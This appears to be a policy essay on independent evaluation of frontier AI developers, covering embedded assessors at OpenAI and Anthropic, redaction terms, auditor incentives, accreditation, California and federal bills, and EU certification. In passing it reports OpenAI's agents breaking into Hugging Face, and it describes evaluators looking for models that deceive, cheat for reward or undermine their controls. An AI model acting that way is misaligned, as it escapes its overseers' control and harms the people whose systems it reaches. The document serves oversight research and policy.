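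When METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see how Anthropic's comments affected the review, including whether METR softened a criticism or Anthropic planned to fix the fault.

### OpenAI's reviewers

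After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked two METR employees and an outside researcher to investigate. METR accepted no payment. The team at first had only two days on site, and two more invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators had no financial incentive to favor OpenAI, but six days left them little time to check the agents' work.

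The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything, even the worst finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

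In September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense when an evaluator finds a flaw that attackers could use, but much less sense when it finds that the company broke a promise.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. It said its efforts supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

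Transluce published its terms in unusual detail. It agreed to a six-week pilot from early December, in which its staff would work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. OpenAI reviews and approves each person Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

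Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category is much broader than the Forum's list and could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. In return, Transluce may disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions and which requests for access OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so an independent body inside OpenAI's structure will see any redacted material.

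Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it had found something alarming in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September, these terms would have kept the finding from the public. METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much such a rule can hide. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's internal models rule out the argument that progress has not sped up apart from a single jump, which someone could still make from the public models alone.

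Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether the company's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls placed on them. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, but it may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to a term quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI also agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable.

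These rights to report a refusal let outsiders know when a developer has withheld something. If a developer can hide both a finding and the fact that it hid it, readers can't infer anything from its silence. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm six statements about how its models behave internally, readers can draw their own conclusions, although they can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

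METR's first task is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the access it agrees on with OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish some of what it learns. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

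Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argues in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees show outside researchers what they are missing. An evaluator who can meet only approved employees will probably miss the employee whose account is most inconvenient for the company.

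OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. Companies also fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, which is a reasonable concern when one nonprofit works inside several companies. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

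The table sets the main arrangements against the Forum's conditions.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | METR on the Hugging Face incident | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fails: a major business partner, paid by Anthropic | Largely met: takes no payment, needs no approval to publish | No payment for METR | Partly met: no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff |
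| Several evaluators | Met together with METR | Met together with Accenture | One small team | Met: one of four assessors |
| Transparency | Unsettled: no reporting standard yet | Close, if redactions stay in the stated areas | Published report | Partly met: broad redactions, no results on internal-only models |
| Funding and access after a bad report | Both depend on Anthropic | Own funds, but access depends on Anthropic | Own funds, access by invitation | No fee to lose, but OpenAI decides on further access |
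| Access of a senior employee | Unsettled: no access standard yet | Met, by Anthropic's account | Fails: six days on site | Fails, by Transluce's own account |

In every arrangement in the table, the developer chose its evaluator and can decline to invite it again. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because it covers safety practices and incidents as well as models. It is also the arrangement for which we rely most on Anthropic's own description, and METR's first reports will show how accurate that description was.

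### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had been fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. He feared that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors".

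OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, remained committed to embedding them and considered working with independent safety organizations a core part of its safety work. It signed those contracts the following month.

Both accounts could be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something true and important, and the company can frighten other employees into silence even if it enforces the rule sincerely. Outsiders don't know what the three researchers shared or whether OpenAI had permitted similar conversations before, so they can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

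Whoever was right, an OpenAI employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will think hard before volunteering a concern to Apollo, especially when Apollo must first tell OpenAI about the conversation. The Forum asked for protection for evaluators, but evaluators learn much of what matters from employees, who may need protection more. After OpenAI announced the November agreements, all three researchers objected that the agreements' structure would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why such talks were needed after Altman's promise.

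### What happens when the payer changes

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to its pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, in which about half of 473 plants stayed under the old system.

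For the other half, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and arranged back-checks, in which independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

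Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

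Some auditing firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules. Much of the improvement is therefore explained by the terms of the work rather than by differences in honesty between firms. Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can change its findings, but it doesn't show how much central payment would achieve alone, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and back-checks. Back-checks would be hard to copy in AI evaluation. An engineer can put a second probe into a chimney and get a reading very close to the true one, but nobody can measure directly whether a model would help someone make a new pathogen. A second team could repeat Anthropic's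 biology tests with the same access, which would expose careless or biased work, but both teams would get the same wrong answer if the tests measure the wrong thing.

The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could punish severe violations. Honest AI audits might change developers' behavior less, at least where no authority can act on the findings.

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict on a much larger scale. Agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. They once charged mainly investors, but since the 1970s they have mostly charged the companies and banks that sell the debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) found that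 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

No one assigned raters at random, so these failures are weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat results. The agencies also used poor models of the housing market, and an honest rater with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. But the agencies failed even though they had long histories of defaults to check their methods against and a reputation for accuracy that was supposed to keep them honest. AI evaluators have no record of catastrophes to check their "safe" findings against, so a lenient evaluator could keep a good reputation for years.

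### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies each contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company on mid-2025 figures, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. It would also rotate assessors who worked with a single company, to keep the two from becoming too close.

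With a pool, developers no longer pay a separate fee for each report. Its main weakness is that the same few companies would supply most of the money. If contributions are voluntary, those companies can reduce them together when they dislike the fund's choices. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money, which would give developers influence from the start. They also note that pooling resources among competitors can raise antitrust questions, and see independent administration as a partial answer. Public funding would avoid dependence on developers, but a government could cut an evaluator's budget because it wanted faster AI development or disliked the evaluator's findings. METR has relied on donations so far, but donors can also stop giving.

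Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own reviewers. The main difficulty is that qualified reviewers are few and specialized. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, while SecureBio studies biological risk, so assigning Apollo to check a pathogen evaluation would be of little use. A lottery could be limited to suitable groups, but if there were only three, each would soon work with the same developers again. Developers would also be unable to reject a reviewer whose security they distrust.

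In 2010, the US Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a version of this idea for finance, in which an outside body would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The commission published its study in 2012 and left the issuer-pays system in place. One common objection was that an agency guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well. In Gujarat, the back-checks and accuracy bonuses gave auditors an incentive to do good work, which is another reason to doubt that assignment would work as well without them. More modestly, developers could keep their main evaluator while an outside body randomly picked a second team to repeat some of that evaluator's work.

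AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), opposes a group of bills under which governments would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that developers would typically choose and pay. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A verifier keeps its fee even if it approves a dangerous model, but an insurer that approves one may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a financial reason to inspect carefully, charge risky developers more and demand better safeguards. Brundage also expects insurers to ask for audits, according to The Decoder.

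The proposal works best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to price and are small enough for them to cover, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data. Koivula and Tlaie, who also favor a role for insurers, warn that AI risks can be systemic and global. Car insurers rely on most drivers not crashing on the same day, but one faulty model could injure thousands of customers at once. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their likelihood.

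Policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If a developer must carry $1 billion of cover, its insurer would lose $1 billion whether an accident cost $1 billion or a pandemic cost $1 trillion. The insurer would have no financial reason to prefer a safeguard against the pandemic over an equally effective one against the smaller accident. If the accident were more likely, the insurer would sensibly spend most of its effort on preventing it, and the claim that a model cannot help create a novel weapon might get the least scrutiny.

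## Accreditation: who checks the reviewers

Developers decided for themselves that METR, Accenture and the other reviewers described above were good enough. A developer could just as easily have picked a consulting firm with no AI experience and called it an independent evaluator. Under accreditation, an authority decides which reviewers are good enough instead.

### From authority to certificate

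In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their AI work. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, had accredited Schellman, the private auditing firm that issued the certificate. Because the board vouches for Schellman, a customer who has never heard of the firm has some reason to trust the certificate.

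To enter such a system, a reviewer submits evidence of its staff's qualifications, its methods and its finances. The accreditor's assessors read the files and usually watch the reviewer audit a real client. After the reviewer is admitted, they return at intervals to check that the quality of its work has not fallen. Accreditors call these checks surveillance. If the assessors find a serious fault, the accreditor can suspend the reviewer until it corrects the fault, or withdraw the accreditation. The reviewer's clients may then have to find another reviewer if it loses its accreditation.

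International standards govern each step. ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditors from selling certification or consulting, which would put them in competition with the firms they judge. It also requires them to reassess each firm at least every five years, with visits no more than two years apart. Under ISO/IEC 17065, which covers firms that certify products, whoever decides whether to grant a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation, and the firm may not design the product or advise its maker. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers firms that audit AI management systems and sets out what their auditors must know about AI.

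None of these standards tests whether a model is dangerous. A management system consists of policies, responsibilities and records, and a company could follow its procedures carefully while applying a reckless threshold. Anthropic's certificate therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2. ISO/IEC 17065 comes closer because it concerns products, but a certifier needs a specification to test the product against, and nobody has agreed on one for testing whether a model can replace a rare weapons expert.

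Accreditation can remove reviewers who falsify results, hide conflicts of interest or employ unqualified staff. It is much less useful for distinguishing an honest reviewer who catches 80 percent of unsafe models from an equally honest one who catches 40 percent, because accreditors, like developers, have no set of models known to be dangerous that they could use to measure the difference.

### Regulation as a service

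The American proposals for accrediting AI reviewers draw a good deal on an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. Under their scheme, the government would set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would oversee them.

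*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes making certification voluntary instead of compulsory. Developers could seek it from a private body authorized by the government, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Because it is voluntary, this version is easier to pass, but people injured by such misuse would lose a claim against the developer without being asked, and would get little safety in return if the certifier were lax.

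Supporters of both versions like keeping technical detail out of statutes. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises a federal bill of this kind for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. This is an advantage because a test can saturate within months.

The harder problem is how the government would know whether its private regulators were succeeding. For self-driving cars, it could set a maximum accident rate and count the accidents. That wouldn't work for AI-assisted pandemics, because the count would stay at zero until it was too late. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, but the scheme assumes that it is bad at judging methods.

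### SB 813 as enacted

California's SB 813 was at first close to Ball's bargain. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have needed a plan for threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. It would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

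Legislators removed both the presumption and the Attorney General's role. By June 2026, the bill would instead have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standards, one for complying with the law and one for companies that wanted to exceed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners could not possibly know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission and both levels of standards from the final bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, although some essays from August report that it had failed.

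The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), assigns this work to the Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the requirements for applying by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Developers can still choose their reviewers, as the plants in Gujarat could under the old system.

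The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These procedures must take into account failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. These grounds are sensible, but the agency will have trouble detecting most of these problems. Each IVO reports annually on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but the law does not require it to report what it found at any developer. The law also does not require the agency to inspect an IVO's work, as an accreditor would under ISO/IEC 17011, though the agency could add inspections to its own rules.

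SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can show the jury a favorable audit, and presumably an injured person can use an unfavorable one as evidence against the developer. A court may have to decide which audits count, because the final law requires the agency to identify existing standards but no longer requires it to issue any.

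A voluntary system with so small a reward may attract few applicants. The Assembly committee's account of earlier bills explains why the legislature settled for one. At least four previous California AI bills had lost their audit requirements, including SB 53, the state's main law on frontier developers. Business groups argued that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and had no proper standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of rules on who may perform them and how. But few firms will invest in becoming auditors while nobody has to buy an audit, and it is hard to require audits while there are few auditors. SB 813 starts by setting the rules for auditors and does not yet require anyone to buy an audit.

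Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the law as a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted in MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". That seems early for California, where the agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria.

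SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs their knowledge, but the engineers will be advising on who is qualified to judge their own companies. Whether the law would protect this cooperation between competitors from antitrust claims is a separate question.

### California's register of auditors

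Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. AB 1405 therefore restricts who may enter the market, unlike SB 813, which offers an optional mark of expertise.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a short description of its services and an account of its procedures, with trade secrets removed. It doesn't have to pass an examination, and the protection comes from rules that apply after registration. The auditor may not audit a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit its own work. It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held a position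 of responsibility at the company in the area under audit. It must disclose in its report any important gaps in its access.

The law covers only audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Its rules might disqualify Accenture from doing those audits for Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group. But an embedded evaluator who attacks a new model to find its weaknesses is probably not doing that kind of audit, so much of the independent review described earlier could continue without registration.

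An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version only bars the individuals working on an audit from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore give it a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

The report goes to the audited company. The state will learn of a bad audit mainly through complaints, and the law makes complaining somewhat easier by letting the public report misconduct online and forbidding auditors to punish employees who report it. The agency may then investigate, and can remove the auditor after giving it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's own rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates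 complaints against them.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut chose to experiment before building a permanent system. Its Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), became law on 27 May 2026 and starts to take effect in October (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). An April analysis of the bill for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection could approve up to five organizations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. An outside policy institute would then evaluate the program and make recommendations.

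Five organizations would be too few to show how a competitive market behaves, and they would probably work mostly on ordinary products rather than weapons. But the outside evaluation is a good idea that California lacks. If the evaluation compares the verifiers' findings with independent checks of the same companies, Connecticut could have better evidence on AI verification than anyone has now.

### The FRONTIER Act

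The federal FRONTIER Act comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's design, because the largest developers would have to participate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in September. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a large Democratic majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts that majority at 259 seats or more.

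As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires two checks. A "large" developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also retain a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer that follows a weak framework could pass the audit every year, and only the IVO would have to object to the framework itself.

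The IVO would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill covers risks from internal use as well as release, so a developer could not avoid review by keeping a dangerous model unreleased. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a report before the government saw it. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

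An official in the Commerce Department would license IVOs, but only those that showed they were independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for every part of the job. The official would have to revoke a license if the IVO misled the department, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete or failed in its duties. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. This would not apply if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so IVOs would have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

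The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO had caused it by willful misconduct. There is a case for this protection, since a firm with annual fees of $20 million could never pay the damages from a pandemic and might refuse the work if it were liable for them. But it also means that a careless IVO risks little except its license.

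The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including independent auditing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists an Illinois law requiring annual audits as one of the bill's intended targets. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive, because they regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire them.

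| | SB 813, original | SB 813, enacted | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves reviewers | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency | Same agency, by registration | Commerce Department |
| Must developers use them? | No | No | No, but anyone selling a covered audit must register | Yes, the very largest |
| Who receives the findings | Legislature and Attorney General get a general annual report | No required recipient | The audited company | Developer and Commerce Department, with a redacted public version |
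| Effect in court | Presumption of reasonable care | Relevant, not conclusive | None specified | Near-immunity for the reviewer |

### Do competing certifiers become lenient?

All of these schemes let the developer choose among several approved reviewers. Scholl objects that competing certifiers gradually become more lenient, because the companies they judge are also their customers.

The worked example shows how strong the incentive to choose a lenient certifier could be. A strict certifier using the test in that example flags one model in eight. Suppose a rival overlooks half of the problems the strict certifier would report, and so flags one in sixteen. If each flagged model costs its developer $400 million in delay, choosing the rival saves the developer an average of $25 million per assessment. That could easily exceed the strict certifier's fee, in which case even waiving the fee would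 not win the client back. A model the rival approves is nearly three times as likely to be unsafe as one the strict certifier approves, but the public bears most of the added risk.

Car inspections provide evidence that competition for customers can make reviewers lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle inspections at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages appeared to use leniency to attract business. The state licensed all of these garages, so licensing did not prevent the leniency. The comparison is imperfect because a garage has thousands of customers and an AI certifier might have three, but losing one of three would hurt far more.

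Defenders of regulatory markets reply that the government can punish lenient verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, supports the FRONTIER Act because the act would let the government revoke a license when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Competition would then reward better methods, and the threat of revocation would keep all verifiers above a minimum standard.

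The threat of losing a license depends on how likely the government is to notice leniency and how much the license is worth. Suppose a certifier could make an extra $20 million in profit by being lenient. If it would lose a license worth $100 million when caught, it has a financial reason to stay strict only if the chance of getting caught is above 20 percent. For a newcomer whose license is worth $40 million, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Newcomers are therefore harder to discipline, which fits the pattern among the garages.

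The FRONTIER Act would raise the chance of detection by letting the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and is probably the bill's best answer to Scholl. But the department would have to be willing to act, and if only two firms could assess the largest developers, revoking one's license would leave the other with more work than it could handle. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so Congress would at least know if there were too few.

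Another reply is that a single certifier could be slow, grow too close to the developers or keep using an outdated test because no rival had shown that there was a better one. This is a good reason to have several certifiers, but it does not require letting developers choose among them. An authority could assign reviewers from a licensed pool and give more work to those whose findings repeat assessments confirmed. The certifiers would still compete, but for the authority's approval rather than the developer's. This system would have the same practical limits as random assignment.

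Scholl's objection seems to me strongest for the most serious risks. Competition improves a service when the buyer wants quality and can recognize it. A developer may want to pass quickly. The public wants quality but can't tell a careful "safe" finding from a lenient one until something goes wrong.

### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has used approved private certifiers for decades, for products from lifts to pacemakers. Governments designate them and notify the European Commission, which is why they are called notified bodies. The EU's AI Act extends this arrangement to some "high-risk" AI, a category that depends mainly on what the AI is for.

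Article 43 sets out when the provider of such a system may certify itself. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, the provider will check its own quality system and technical documents and then declare that the product complies, without involving a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may certify themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant official European standards or, in some cases, common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's existing procedure, which often requires a notified body.

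Self-certification is sensible where a detailed standard exists, because the provider has less room to invent an easy test. It is harder to justify for hiring or credit, where the provider can certify itself whether or not it follows an official standard. Article 43 also does not apply to a general-purpose model itself, such as Claude. The Act regulates these models separately and does not require a notified body to approve them, so Europe's certification system does not directly help check a claim such as Anthropic's on CB-2.

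A provider that needs a notified body may choose any qualified one, which leaves the system open to Scholl's objection. The Act makes an exception for biometric systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities. For these, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose its reviewer.

The best-known failure of the European system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design, and hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French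 medical regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered what PIP was buying if it had checked the company's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to act only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV could therefore meet its routine obligations and still miss a fraud that lasted for years.

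The fault lay largely in what those rules required TÜV to check, so replacing TÜV with another accredited body might have changed little. The EU responded by tightening the rules for notified bodies, and its 2017 medical device regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act's procedure is stronger than the old one in some respects. A notified body can examine training data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, gain access to the trained model. But none of the procedure's periodic audits has to be unannounced.

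An AI developer could deceive a reviewer in much the same way, by presenting a well-behaved model for testing while running a different one internally. The equivalent of PIP's invoices would be records of computing use, which could reveal a training run the developer had not mentioned. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could demand such records if it reasonably needed them.

PIP's victims could also sue the certifier for ordinary negligence. Schmitt lost in Germany, but an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in 2021. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, people harmed in an AI catastrophe could not bring a negligence claim against a licensed IVO.

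## Disclosure and liability for false safety claims

A license doesn't guarantee that a reviewer's findings are right, so other experts still need to be able to check a safety claim themselves. To do so, they must know what the developer tested, how hard it tried and what it left out. They also need a reason to believe the developer, which the law can provide by punishing false statements.

### What a checkable disclosure contains

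A university biologist who doubted Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 would need seven kinds of information to check it.

| What the developer discloses | What the biologist can do with it |
|---|---|
| The threshold, and the results that would have crossed it | See whether the developer moved the line after seeing the scores |
| The test set: how many questions, of what type, with an example | Judge how closely the tests resemble the feared task |
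| Elicitation: the model version, active safeguards, methods and effort | Judge whether a more determined user would get more out of the model |
| Raw results for every test | Notice a flattering average or a missing test |
| Uncertainty: margins of error and number of runs | Tell a real difference from luck |
| Outside reviewers' access, time and disagreements | Decide how much their endorsement is worth |
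| What the developer withheld, and why | Know what to take on trust |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned much of this into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria are questions about the developer's report, such as whether it names the exact version of the model. One covers which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer wrote them down before testing. If Anthropic had written down such results before its influence-campaign test, it would have found it harder to class Mythos 5.1's high score as inconclusive.

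STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test. It also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and leaves out trials that compare people working with and without a model's help, which may be better evidence of danger.

### How published reports score

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for three leading models from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, counting alternative criteria once. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete. For any one test, Anthropic's report for Claude Opus 4 fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and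 Google DeepMind's report for Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report for o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete conditions that would have proved their conclusions wrong.

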